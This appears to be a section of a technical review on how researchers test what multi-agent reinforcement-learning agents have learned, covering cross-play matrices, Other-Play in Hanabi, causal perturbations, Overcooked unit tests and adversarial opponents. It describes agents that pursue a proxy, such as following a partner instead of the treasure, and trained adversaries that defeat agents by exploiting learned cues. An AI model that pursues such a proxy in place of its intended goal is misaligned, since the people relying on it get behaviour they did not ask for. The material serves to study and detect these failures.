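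### Co-players that reveal little

A new co-player does not help if it hardly affects the agent's situation. If it works in another room and the agent's reward does not depend on it, the transitions that matter stay the same. The two halves of the matrix in the rank test are then identical, so the researcher learns no more than from one environment. Kleine Büning and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to learners with enough influence over the transitions.

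Tests with scripted co-players can leave part of an agent's reward unidentified. Rolland and colleagues proved that if part of the state changes independently of the agent and the rest of the state, no number of environments is enough to identify the full reward. Their examples include the weather and the stock market, and a bot that walks a fixed route would also meet this condition. If an agent received a bonus whenever the bot stood on a red square, the bonus would never show in the agent's behaviour, because nothing the agent does can affect where the bot stands.

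A researcher can often predict an agent's behaviour without knowing its full reward. Rolland and colleagues gave a condition under which any reward that fits the agent in two environments will also produce optimal behaviour in a third. In a grid where wind pushed the agents, they could not recover the reward, but observing agents under four wind patterns was enough to train an optimal agent for other patterns. In the treasure room, the researcher also cannot learn some facts about the agent's reward, because the partner ignores the agent. The researcher can still tell whether the agent is seeking the treasure or following the partner, because the two goals lead it to different doors.

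An agent's goals are harder to infer when its co-player has a memory. Suppose a partner trades with the agent but stops for good if the agent ever takes its coin. An agent that leaves the coin alone may care about the partner, or may want to keep trading. A researcher who records only the players' positions, and not what the partner remembers, will see the agent pass up what looks like a free coin and may wrongly infer altruism.

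Adding the history to the state solves this in principle, but the number of states grows quickly. If two players have five actions each, three steps of memory make 15,625 possible histories for every arrangement of the board. The problem is even harder when the partner is still learning. Villin and Dimitrakakis avoid one form of this problem by assuming that the agents in a group already know one another's rewards, since otherwise their behaviour would shift as they learned more about each other.

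### Why training leaves proxies in place

Training responds to average return, so a partner's rare mistakes may not remove a habit of following, even though a single episode with an anti-expert can reveal it. Suppose the expert in the treasure room picks the wrong door once in 1,000 episodes, and the agent makes no random errors of its own. An agent that always follows earns 0.999 on average, while one that always seeks the treasure earns 1. A researcher who looked at the one unusual episode could tell the two agents apart, but a training process that stops once the average return is within 0.005 of the best could produce either.

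Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a general version of this. They assume that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that training finds some policy within *ε* of the best average return. A fraction *α* of the training situations are distinguishing, meaning that a policy that is ideal for the proxy can fall short on the true goal by more than *C*. In the other situations, every policy that is ideal for the proxy is also ideal for the true goal. If *α* is no larger than *ε*, at least one policy that training could accept pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment. If a fraction *β* of the situations after deployment are distinguishing, this policy falls short of the best return on the true goal by more than *β* times *C*.

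A policy that pursues the proxy loses nothing in ordinary situations and at most 1 in distinguishing ones, so its average loss in training is at most *α*. The theorem shows that such a policy can survive training, but not how likely training is to produce it.

Their second theorem concerns a different objective, minimax expected regret. Regret is the agent's shortfall from the best possible return. Training tries to minimise the agent's expected regret when an imaginary adversary chooses situations to make it as large as possible. Any policy within *ε* of the optimum for this objective is also within *ε* of the best return under every possible mix of the same situations, because if it lost more than that in some maze, the adversary would present only that maze.

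This guarantee assumes that the agent can see which situation it is in. Otherwise, the bound must allow for regret that no policy could avoid. This matters with co-players because an agent that cannot see the treasure may have to lose some reward before discovering that its guide is unreliable.

The experiments trained a simulated mouse in three kinds of maze. When training drew mazes at random, the mouse kept going to the corner until about 10% of training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. In the second kind, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and separating the two in about 1% of mazes was enough. In the third, the mouse trained with 3 keys and 10 chests and was then tested with 10 keys and 3 chests. A mouse that had learned to value keys for themselves would keep collecting more than it could use. Preventing this also took about 10%.

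Training that favoured mazes with high regret usually needed fewer distinguishing mazes. The most successful method kept a stock of high-regret mazes, made small edits to them and calculated regret exactly. It worked in all three tasks at every proportion of distinguishing mazes above zero that the researchers tried, down to 1 in 100,000. With none, it could succeed only if its edits created some.

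Using exact regret gave the method a considerable advantage, because it requires knowing the best possible return in every maze. When the method had to estimate the best return from the highest seen so far, it did worse on the keys and chests than random sampling. In mazes with few chests, the mouse rarely achieved a high return by chance, so the method underestimated the best possible return and missed the mazes that would have been most useful.

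None of these experiments had co-players, but the same approach could select training partners. The program would need to be able to produce an anti-expert, and it should select partners by the agent's regret rather than simply by its low score. If a partner blocks both doors, no agent can get the treasure, so the agent's regret is zero and it has nothing to learn. An anti-expert leaves the treasure within reach, so an agent that follows it has a regret of 1. The best return is obvious in the treasure room, but finding it in a larger game may require training a separate best response to each partner.

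## How is a cross-play matrix built, and what does it show?

An anti-expert is a good test partner when a researcher already suspects that an agent follows its guide. A researcher without such a suspicion can get unfamiliar partners by repeating the training. The agents in each repetition learn only with one another, so agents from different repetitions have never played together. The researcher then pairs the agents in every combination and records their returns in a table called a cross-play matrix, which has training partners on the diagonal and unfamiliar partners everywhere else.

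### From training runs to a table of returns

For a game with two players, the procedure has five steps:

1. Train several pairs of agents in separate runs. In the simplest version, the runs differ only in their seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator.
2. Freeze every policy, so that no agent learns during the test.
3. Pair player 1 from each run with player 2 from every run, including its own. Five runs give 25 pairings.
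4. Play many episodes with each pairing and average the returns.
5. Enter each average in the table, with a row for player 1's run and a column for player 2's.

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues introduced this table in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) and called it a joint policy correlation matrix. They wanted to measure how closely agents trained by independent learning were fitted to the partners they trained with.

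Write *M*<sub>*ij*</sub> for the average return when player 1 comes from run *i* and player 2 from run *j*. With *n* runs, two averages summarise the table:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} M_{ii} \qquad\qquad O = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} M_{ij}$$

*D* is the self-play mean, averaged over the diagonal cells, and *O* is the cross-play mean, averaged over all the other cells. Lanctot and colleagues divide the difference between them by *D* to get the proportional loss, (*D* − *O*)/*D*. This is the expected share of self-play return lost when the members of a pair come from different runs.

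Each pair of runs fills two cells, because either run can supply player 1, and the two cells can differ widely. Suppose two robots must deliver a box that either could carry alone, and a delivery is worth 10. In run A, player 1 learned to carry and player 2 to rest, while in run B they learned the reverse. If player 1 comes from A and player 2 from B, both carry and the pair scores 10. If player 1 comes from B and player 2 from A, both rest and the pair scores 0. A researcher who tried only one arrangement would report either perfect coordination or none, so the score for two runs should be the average of both cells, here 5.

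Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, argue that this sort of free-riding is a common reason for failure with new partners. In their model, all the players share a reward, but effort reduces the payoff only of the player who makes it, so resting is a good policy as long as the partner works. They therefore train each agent as if its partner might deviate in a harmful way. The worst thing a hard-working partner can do is stop, which hurts a resting agent most. They prove that in two-player games of this kind, sufficiently cautious players cannot settle into an arrangement where one does much more of the work than the other.

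Games with more players need larger tables. With four players and five runs, there are 625 ways to fill the seats, and only five of them take all four players from the same run. Lanctot and colleagues suggest sampling from the other 620 when there are too many to play. They also suggest keeping a separate table for each player, since a change of partners may hurt one role more than another.

### Laser tag and apples

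Lanctot and colleagues tried their measure on three games in small grid worlds. In laser tag, two rivals move around a map firing beams of light. Each sees 17 squares ahead, ten to either side and two behind. A player earns a point by hitting the other twice, which sends the other back to a starting position. In the gathering game, the players collect apples that grow back at a fixed rate. In the pathfinding game, both earn a point once both have reached their destinations. The researchers ran 100 episodes with each pairing and summed the two players' returns.

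| Game and map | Training partners (*D*) | Strangers (*O*) | Loss | Loss after training against a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 5.5% |
| Laser tag, small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% | 8.2% |
| Laser tag, small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 15.0% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Pathfinding | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% | Below 0 |

(The published means for the small3 map give a loss of 60.7% rather than 62.5%, and 13.1% rather than 8.2% after the alternative training, so there is probably a slip in that row. It does not affect the pattern.)

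When paired with strangers, the laser-tag agents lost between a third and nearly three quarters of their joint return, although the strangers had the same reward, map and training procedure as their old rivals. The loss was larger on larger maps, where each player saw a smaller part of the map. Each cell is the sum of both players' points, so we can see that the pair scored fewer tags, but not which player did worse.

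In the gathering game the loss was only 0.3%. Lanctot and colleagues attribute this to collecting apples requiring no coordination. The apple collectors' results depended less on their co-players, so the smaller loss is no evidence that they had learned a better goal than the laser-tag players.

The last column of the table shows results from a different training method. Lanctot and colleagues began with players that moved at random, then added levels of agents. The agents at each level trained against a mixture of policies from their own level and those below, and the program kept adjusting the proportions. With ten levels, the loss in laser tag fell by 28.7, 54.3 and 56.7 percentage points on the three maps. The first few levels produced most of the benefit. On the largest map, the loss was 24.6% with three levels, 15.6% with five and 15.0% with ten. In exchange, some agents scored slightly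 lower with their training partners. On the smallest map, the self-play mean fell from 30.44 to 28.20 while the cross-play mean rose from 20.03 to 26.63.

### What a gap says about objectives

In a simple example, two delivery robots meet in a narrow corridor and each picks a side at the same moment. If both keep to their own left, or both to their own right, they pass and earn 10. Otherwise they block each other and earn 0. A researcher trains four pairs, each in a separate run. The pairs in runs 1 and 2 learn to pass on the left, and those in runs 3 and 4 learn to pass on the right.

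| | Run 1 (left) | Run 2 (left) | Run 3 (right) | Run 4 (right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Run 1 (left)** | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Run 2 (left)** | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Run 3 (right)** | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| **Run 4 (right)** | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The diagonal mean is 10. Of the 12 other cells, four are 10 and eight are 0, so the cross-play mean is 40/12, or 3.33. The gap between the two means is 6.67, a proportional loss of 66.7%, which is about as large as the loss on the harder laser-tag maps.

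The robots in all four runs pursue the same reward, and each plays a best response to the partner it trained with. They fail with some strangers only because they learned different conventions. When a robot from run 1 blocks a robot from run 3, its goal could be to keep left, or it could be to get past while expecting the other robot to keep left. In this game the robots choose at the same moment and meet only once, so both descriptions predict the same move with every partner. A cross-play matrix therefore could not distinguish them, however many runs it included.

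A matrix can also miss a wrong goal entirely. Suppose four separate runs in the treasure room all produce agents that follow their experts. When a researcher pairs each agent with the expert from another run, the agent reaches the treasure as often as before, because every expert picks the right door. *D* and *O* are equal, even though all four agents are followers. Cross-play can expose habits that differ between runs, but not a proxy that every run learns and every run's partners support.

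The layout of the table is often more informative than the two means. In the corridor example, the high and low cells form blocks, which suggests incompatible conventions. An agent that is merely bad at the game would instead produce a low row or column, because it does poorly with every partner.

The proportional loss also depends on where the reward scale starts. If the operator pays each pair of robots an extra 10 per episode whatever they do, *D* becomes 20, *O* becomes 13.33 and the loss halves to 33.3%, although the robots behave as before and the gap is still 6.67. Lanctot and colleagues give the simple formula for games without negative rewards, but comparing percentages between even those games is risky. The formula also leaves out what a best response to the stranger could have earned.

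### Other-Play and the removal of arbitrary choices

If arbitrary conventions cause the gap, training that prevents agents from adopting them should close it. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced a training method based on this principle. Zero-shot coordination means cooperating with a new partner without practising together first.

Their method, Other-Play, uses the symmetries of a game, which are ways of relabelling it that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. Swapping left and right in the corridor is one. Self-play looks for the pair of policies that earns the most together. Other-Play looks for the pair that earns the most on average when a random symmetry *φ* relabels one partner's world:

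$$\max_{\pi^1,\, \pi^2} \; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[\, J\big(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\big) \right]$$

Here *J* is the average return of the two policies. In practice, the program draws a new relabelling for each agent at the start of every episode, so the agents cannot learn to rely on the labels.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers and get a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, which works with their training partners but usually fails with an agent from another run. Nothing distinguishes the nine levers, so agents from different runs match one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. Agents trained with Other-Play pull the tenth lever, because it is the only one they can identify however the levers are labelled.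 They therefore get 0.9 with agents from other Other-Play runs as well as with their training partners.

The main test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards but their own. They give each other a limited number of hints about colours and numbers, and try to build five coloured stacks in order, for a maximum of 25 points. Pairs that practise together often give their hints private meanings. In one case, an agent hinted at a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) notes that the colours can be renamed in 120 ways without changing the game.

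Hu and colleagues trained 12 pairs with each of four methods, using four network designs and three seeds, and played 10,000 games with every pairing. Two of the methods also trained the agent to predict whether each of its cards was playable, discardable or unknown.

| Training method | Training partners | Strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
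| Self-play with prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores with training partners are almost identical, so they could not be used to predict how the agents would score with strangers. Other-Play alone removed about 60% of the gap. This is good evidence that much of the original failure came from arbitrary uses of colour, since relabelling the colours changes nothing else about the game. The prediction task also helped, and Hu and colleagues attribute this to agents relying more on solid information about the cards. Individual runs also strongly affected the averages. Leaving out the worst of the 12 models trained with the prediction task but without Other-Play raised their cross-play mean from 17.65 to 21.09.

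Other-Play cannot remove every convention. One of its agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Because every colour means the same thing, relabelling the colours does not change this convention. The designer must also know the game's symmetries in advance. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) relaxes this requirement by learning a wider set of transformations, including some that go beyond relabelling.

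Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, closed the gap without giving the program any information about symmetries. They used a standard independent-learning algorithm that gives agents a small bonus for keeping their choices random, and changed only the size of that bonus. In the corridor, one robot's slight tendency to go left makes going left more rewarding for its partner, which in turn strengthens the first robot's tendency. A large bonus for randomness counteracts this tendency before it can become a convention. After training, they removed the randomness by having each agent always take its most probable action.

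In two-player Hanabi, increasing the weight on the bonus from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the average score with strangers from 15.45 to 24.45, while the score with training partners hardly moved, from 24.51 to 24.48. With four players, the average score with strangers rose from 0.31 to 24.10. The game and its reward stayed the same. The agents with the smaller bonus could already score well with their training partners, so a private code is a much more likely explanation for their failures with strangers than a different goal.

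Forkel and colleagues proved that in an idealised version of training, a large enough bonus leads to the same policy from any starting point, and that this policy respects every symmetry of the game. The policy can still be a poor one. In one of their examples, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob guesses which, scoring 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch a light on or off as a signal, show Bob the animal for a penalty, or end the game for 1 point. Pairs that share a code for the light score 10, but pairs with opposite codes score −10. If the penalty is 3, a large bonus leads Alice to show the animal, for a total of 7. If it is 8, showing the animal would still earn 2, but a bonus large enough to prevent private codes also makes Bob's guesses so unreliable that Alice ends the game for 1 point. Agents from different runs then do as well together as agents from the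 same run, but they score only 1 point, so a gap of zero has to be read alongside the scores.

### How unfamiliar must a stranger be?

Agents that differ only in seed are the least unfamiliar co-players, since they share an algorithm, a network design and all the small coding decisions. An independent team implementing the same algorithm from a published description would make some of these decisions differently. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether these differences matter for Other-Play in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*.

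In August 2026, Wolski and colleagues reported on 22 implementations, each trained with eight seeds, giving 176 policies. The implementations differed in the type and depth of the network, its initial weights, the learning-rate schedule and how strongly later rewards counted, among other details. The agents played Yokai, a cooperative benchmark that other researchers had proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. Wolski and colleagues discarded 11 implementations whose agents scored below 5 even with their own training partners, because a failure by incompetent agents would reveal nothing about coordination. In the other 11, agents that had not trained together averaged 4.89 when they came from the same implementation and 4.85 when they came from different ones. The 95% confidence intervals were 4.61 to 5.17 and 4.75 to 4.94, so the second lies entirely within the first.

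This is reassuring for the many studies that vary only the seed. But the evidence covers only one game, one underlying learning algorithm and one method of training for coordination, and a single team wrote all the variants. Other-Play is also designed to make agents insensitive to arbitrary differences, so agents trained with ordinary self-play might be more sensitive to them.

Wolski and colleagues also warn against the common practice of treating every pair as an independent result when calculating the uncertainty in a cross-play mean. Eight runs give 28 different pairs, but each run appears in seven of them. In one of the implementations, three of the eight runs produced noticeably weaker agents, which affected 18 of the 28 pairs. Poor coordination across many pairs may therefore come from just three unlucky training runs. To avoid this problem, the researchers used each run in only one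 pairing per implementation when they estimated the error. Playing all the pairs is still a reasonable way to calculate the mean.

The corridor example shows how a small matrix can mislead. Its 12 off-diagonal cells depend on only four choices of side. If each run picks a side at random, all four runs will agree in one eighth of experiments, and the researcher will see no gap. Three runs will agree in half of experiments, giving a cross-play mean of 5. In the remaining three eighths, the mean will be 3.33, as in the table. Running more episodes with the same robots would not help, because the uncertainty comes from the small number of runs.

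A stranger can also come from a different algorithm or a different way of producing partners. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (October 2026), Simmons, De Ath and Everson studied four families of partners in a version of Lunar Lander where the tested agent fires the main engine and its partner fires the side thrusters. The first family had human-like reaction delays and perceptual limits. The second came from a population of agents trained against one another, the third consisted of snapshots of self-play agents at different skill levels, and the fourth had trained jointly with a main-engine agent.

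The researchers trained ten agents with each family of partners and tested every agent with 15 partners from each family, for a total of 96,000 episodes. The test partners were new to the agents, except that each agent in the fourth group met one partner it had trained with. The diagonal of this matrix therefore shows results with new partners from the family each agent trained with, whereas the diagonal of an ordinary cross-play matrix shows results with the training partners.

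| Family the agent trained with | New partners from that family | Partners from the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like delays | 203.4 | 266.6 |
| Population | 277.9 | 242.9 |
| Snapshots | 280.1 | 232.6 |
| Joint training | 242.7 | 222.7 |

With partners from other families, agents trained with the population did about 35 points worse, and those trained with the snapshots did about 48 points worse. Jointly trained agents did about 20 points worse, but that drop could be due to chance. Simmons and colleagues assessed the role of chance by recalculating the results 5,000 times, randomly resampling both the trained agents and the partners to account for each one appearing in many pairings.

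The agents trained with delayed partners scored about 63 points higher with other families than with delayed partners, because delayed partners were the hardest for every agent to work with. A gap between two groups of partners therefore reflects how good the partners are as well as how familiar they are. When Simmons and colleagues compared agents on the same two families of partners, neither of which the agents had trained with, those trained with delayed partners did about as well as those trained with the population or the snapshots.

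People are even less familiar co-players than other agents. Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board-game club to play one game of Hanabi with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. The members averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in seed, so its cross-play score was a poor guide to its performance with humans. Simmons and colleagues plan to test with 100 people whether cross-play scores at least rank agents in the same order as scores with humans do. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) extends the question to language models.

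A driving study from February 2026 shows how the choice of unfamiliar co-player can change the result. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to imitate human drivers in Boston, then adapted it to Singapore through self-play on a map of the city. They repeated the adaptation with five seeds and built 5-by-5 matrices by pairing the resulting policies. Cars did as well with cars from other runs as with copies of themselves. At the most successful stage of training, for example, they reached their destinations 94.3% of the time in both cases.

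However, all five runs started from imitation of the same human drivers, and the training penalised them for straying far from it. Wang and colleagues think this is why the runs did not develop different conventions. It also means that the matrix could not reveal any habit the runs had inherited from their common starting point.

Wang and colleagues then put the adapted cars among recordings of real human traffic, and the success rate fell. They suggest that the cars had learned to merge and yield on the assumption that others would do the same. But the recorded cars followed their original paths whatever the tested car did, so they could not brake or make room for it. This may have made some situations harder for any driver. To tell whether the success rate fell because the other cars had different driving habits or because they did not respond at all, a researcher would need cars that have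 different habits but do react to the tested car.

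## What does changing one partner's behaviour reveal?

The recorded drivers that Wang and colleagues used were both unfamiliar and unresponsive, which makes the effects of the two traits hard to separate. A controlled perturbation avoids this problem. The researcher keeps the agent, map, rules and starting position the same, changes only one feature of a co-player's behaviour or of what the agent sees of it, and compares the agent's actions with and without the change. For example, economists test pricing algorithms by forcing one to cut its price and watching how its rival responds.

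### Observing and intervening

Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) set out the logic of such experiments in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*. In one case, a red agent and a blue agent stand in a corridor and step left or right at the same time. One leads by picking a direction at random, and the other tries to match it but sometimes moves at random. The two nearly always move together, and this is equally likely whichever of them leads, so the probability that blue is the leader stays at 0.5 however long a researcher watches.

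The researcher then forces red to step left. If blue leads, it ignores the push and goes left half the time. If blue follows, it usually goes left too (about 89% of the time, judging by the published results). Bayes' rule gives the probability that blue leads if it goes left after the push:

$$\Pr(\text{blue leads} \mid do(\text{red left}),\ \text{blue left}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.89} = 0.36$$

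If the researcher pushes red left and blue goes right, the probability that blue leads is 0.82. The notation *do* means that the researcher set red's move rather than observing it. A forced move no longer depends on whatever normally determines red's direction, so any remaining link between the two agents' moves must run from red to blue. One push is weak evidence, but if blue copies five pushes in a row, the probability that it leads falls to about 5%. The researcher should vary the direction of the pushes, because a blue agent that always went left would otherwise look like a follower.

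A simulator allows an even closer comparison. The chance events in a simulated run all come from its seed, so a researcher can rewind the run to a chosen step, change only the partner's move and play on with the same seed. If the agent's next action differs, the changed move must be the cause. Differences many steps later are harder to interpret, because by then the change may have left the players and objects in different places.

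An agent that responds to its partner may still be pursuing the intended goal. If it wants the treasure, it should take account of a partner that knows where the treasure is or blocks the way to it. The most useful perturbations therefore either change something irrelevant to the intended goal or, like the anti-expert, create a situation in which the goal and the suspected habit would lead to different actions. Finding such a change takes ingenuity. Déletang and colleagues admit that the misleading cues were easy to spot by eye in their small grid worlds, but won't be in general.

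The same method works on messages. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that recalculates a language model's choice in the same situation with seven versions of the message it received. Replacing the partner's message with unrelated text in the same format tests whether the content matters. Showing the unrelated text with and without that formatting tests whether the apparent sender matters.

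Changing several things at once can still be a good way to find out whether a behaviour is possible. *Fig* (2026) presents an automated tool that builds games to draw out behaviour such as betrayal. In one run, 168 of its 177 pairings of a game with a behaviour combined changes to the opponent, the game's rules or the player's instructions. If a player betrayed an opponent that was unusually trusting and also had to move first, a researcher would need to make each change separately to find out which one mattered.

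### Unit tests for cooks

Software engineers write unit tests, which feed a program an unusual input and check that it gives the right output. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues did the same for agents that play Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it. Both receive 20 points for each soup.

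The tests fall into three groups. In the first, the kitchen is unusual in some way, and the right response is the same whoever the partner is. In the second, the right response depends on the partner, but the agent can work out that response from what it sees at that moment. In the third, the agent has to remember what the partner has been doing.

| Kind of test | Situation | Response that counts as a pass |
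|---|---|---|
| Odd kitchen | A finished soup is on the counter | Pick it up and deliver it |
| Odd kitchen | The agent is holding a useless object | Put it down |
| Odd partner | The partner blocks the supply of something the agent needs | Take one from the counter |
| Odd partner | Both hold the same object and the partner is closer to using it | Put the object down |
| Odd partner | The agent is in the partner's way | Move aside |
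| Odd partner, memory needed | The partner stands still | Take over its tasks |
| Odd partner, memory needed | The partner moves at random | Take over its tasks |

To pass, the agent must respond in the expected way within a time limit. The researchers kept only situations where the right response would be obvious to a person. They made several versions of each, with slightly different starting positions, because irrelevant details can change what a learned agent does. They ran the tests 50 times and used the average proportion of passes as the score.

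As a check, a hand-designed planning program took the same tests. It scored 86% on those with unusual kitchens, 95% on those with unusual partners and 75% on those meant to need memory. The program had almost no memory, so an agent can evidently pass many of the memory tests without keeping track of its partner. None of the trained agents scored above 65% overall.

The researchers also measured each agent's average reward with 20 simulated human players it had not trained with. Changes in reward often did not match changes in test scores. Starting training episodes from situations that had come up in games between people, rather than always from the normal starting position, clearly raised test scores. However, average reward stayed the same for agents that trained with imitations of human players and fell for agents that trained with planning programs. Training with a mixture of both kinds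 of partner raised average reward but left test scores about the same as training with imitations alone. The gain in reward came entirely from one of the four kitchens.

Average reward can hide these failures because ordinary games rarely reach the situations in the tests. But not every failure is evidence about an agent's goal. An agent that stops working because there are too many plates on the counter most likely lacks a skill. A failure with an idle partner is more relevant to the agent's goal if the same agent can deliver a soup it finds on the counter, because it then has much of the skill it needs and may be leaving the job to a partner that always used to do it. Knott and colleagues report averages for each group of tests, which do not show how often this happened.

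*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) varies the size of the perturbation. At each step, the partner ignores its trained policy with probability *δ* and takes a fixed action instead, such as moving in one direction. The paper plots *R*(*δ*)/*R*(0), the share of the original return that the pair keeps. Agents trained to avoid risk kept their returns well in Overcooked. But a partner that wastes half its moves lowers the return any agent could get, so this ratio does not measure the agent's regret.

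### Opponents that win by falling over

Unit tests can find only the weaknesses that someone thought to test for. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) searched for weaknesses automatically. They took simulated robots that had learned competitive games through self-play, froze the policy of one player, the victim, and trained a new opponent, the adversary, to beat it. Because the victim was frozen, training the adversary was an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training.

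In a game called You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to get past a blocker and reach a finish line. The usual blocker won 47% of games, while an adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It crumpled to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over even though the adversary hadn't touched it. In a penalty shoot-out, the adversarial goalkeeper didn't stand up either.

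Gleave and colleagues suspected that seeing the adversarial blocker was disrupting the runner's behaviour. To test this, they fixed the part of the runner's input that gives the blocker's joint positions, so that the blocker always appeared to be in a typical starting position. They changed nothing else about either agent.

| | Games the blocker won when the runner could see it | Games the blocker won when the runner could not |
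|---|---|---|
| Usual blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | At most 1% |

The runner did much worse against the usual blocker when it could not see its opponent, so it had been using that information well. But when it could not see the adversary, it won 99% of their games. The adversary's fallen body was therefore not a serious physical obstacle, and the runner could still reach the line. It had been losing because its movements depended on the opponent's posture, a cue that had helped it against the rivals it trained with. The researchers replaced all the opponent's observed joint positions at once, so the experiment does not show which part of the posture mattered.

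Unlike the agent that competently followed the anti-expert, the runner fell over, which does not look like successful pursuit of any goal. The masking experiment identifies the cue the runner relied on, but it gives no reason to think the runner had a goal other than reaching the line.

The adversary's unfamiliarity alone does not explain why the runner failed. The researchers also tried an opponent that moved at random and one that lay lifeless. Neither resembled the runner's training rivals, yet each won less than 1% of games. A strange posture worked only if training had selected it for its effect on this runner. The controls were less clear in the penalty shoot-out, where random and lifeless goalkeepers won between 30% and 50% of the time.

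In sumo wrestling, a player that falls over loses, so the adversary could not use the same trick and instead learned to kneel in a stable position in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than ordinary opponents did. It did worse still when both wrestlers had four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the adversary having fewer joint positions with which to confuse the victim (15 rather than 24), although four legs may also make a wrestler harder to topple.

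Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate in You Shall Not Pass from 87% to around 10%. A runner trained only against the adversary lost its skill against the usual blocker. Training against both worked better, but the usual blocker still won 57% of games, up from 48%. Repeating the attack on the retrained runners produced new adversaries that won at least as often as the first. These won by lying on the ground and tripping the runner up, so retraining seems to have reduced the runner's dependence on posture but left another weakness.

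Trained adversaries later defeated leading Go programs, and other researchers extended the method to games where the players' interests only partly conflict. Teams are harder to test this way. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises an earlier attack that took over one member of a cooperative team. The team might have failed because the hostile member misled the others, or because it had lost a member. Making one member act at random alone raised the failure rate sharply.

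### Why hostile partners reveal little

A hostile partner can cause failure even more easily in a cooperative game. In Overcooked, it can stand at the delivery counter so that nobody can serve a soup. Every agent paired with it then scores zero, whatever its ability or goal.

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) calls this self-sabotage because the partner ruins its own reward too. The table shows a small game like those the paper uses to explain it. Both players receive the number in the cell where their choices meet.

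| | Partner plays C | Partner plays D | Partner plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays A** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Agent plays B** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

A partner that wants to minimise the agent's score will always play E. The agent then gets −1 whether it plays A or B, so its regret is zero, as it was with the partner that blocked both doors. If the agent always plays A, a partner that plays D exposes a real weakness, because the agent could have earned 1 by playing B.

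Lauffer and colleagues rule out E by requiring a test partner to be sensible towards somebody. More precisely, its policy must be a best response to at least one policy that the other player might follow, though not necessarily to the policy of the agent under test. The search for a damaging partner becomes:

$$\min_{\pi_p}\; U(\pi_{\text{agent}}, \pi_p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi_p \in \mathrm{BR}(\pi') \text{ for some } \pi'$$

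Here *U* is the tested agent's average return, *π*<sub>*p*</sub> is the partner's policy and BR(*π′*) is the set of best responses to *π′*. The rule allows playing D, because it is the best response to an agent that plays B, and forbids playing E, because it is never a best response. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, the rule changes nothing, because an opponent that minimises the victim's reward also maximises its own. The rule would therefore allow the behaviour of the blocker that won by falling over.

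To find such partners, Lauffer and colleagues add a third agent, the manipulator. The test partner trains almost entirely with the manipulator, and only to earn as much reward as it can. The manipulator is trained to behave so that the partner, by learning to work well with it, picks up habits that will do badly with the tested agent. In each round of training, the program calculates how practising with the manipulator would change the partner, measures how the changed partner would do with the tested agent, and adjusts the manipulator to lower that score. After training, the researchers discard the manipulator and keep the partner.

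An Overcooked agent scored 240 points with its training partner in a cramped kitchen, but 4.6 with a new partner. The agent had learned to move around the kitchen clockwise and the new partner moved counterclockwise, so each kept waiting for the other to get out of the way. Moving counterclockwise also works when both players do it. The low score therefore shows that the agent could not abandon a convention, but it is not evidence that the agent was optimising for anything other than making soup.

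A second game shows that the choice of search matters too. Two players collect red and green coins, and earn a reward when they meet and each produces a coin of the same colour. In the version tested, they can't see each other's position. The researchers compared an unrestricted adversary with two sensible ones. One searched for the lowest score, and the other for the largest regret, which it estimated by training another agent to do well with the same partner.

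| Training of the tested agent | Score in training | Unrestricted adversary | Sensible partner, lowest score | Sensible partner, largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| With sensible partners chosen for low scores | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
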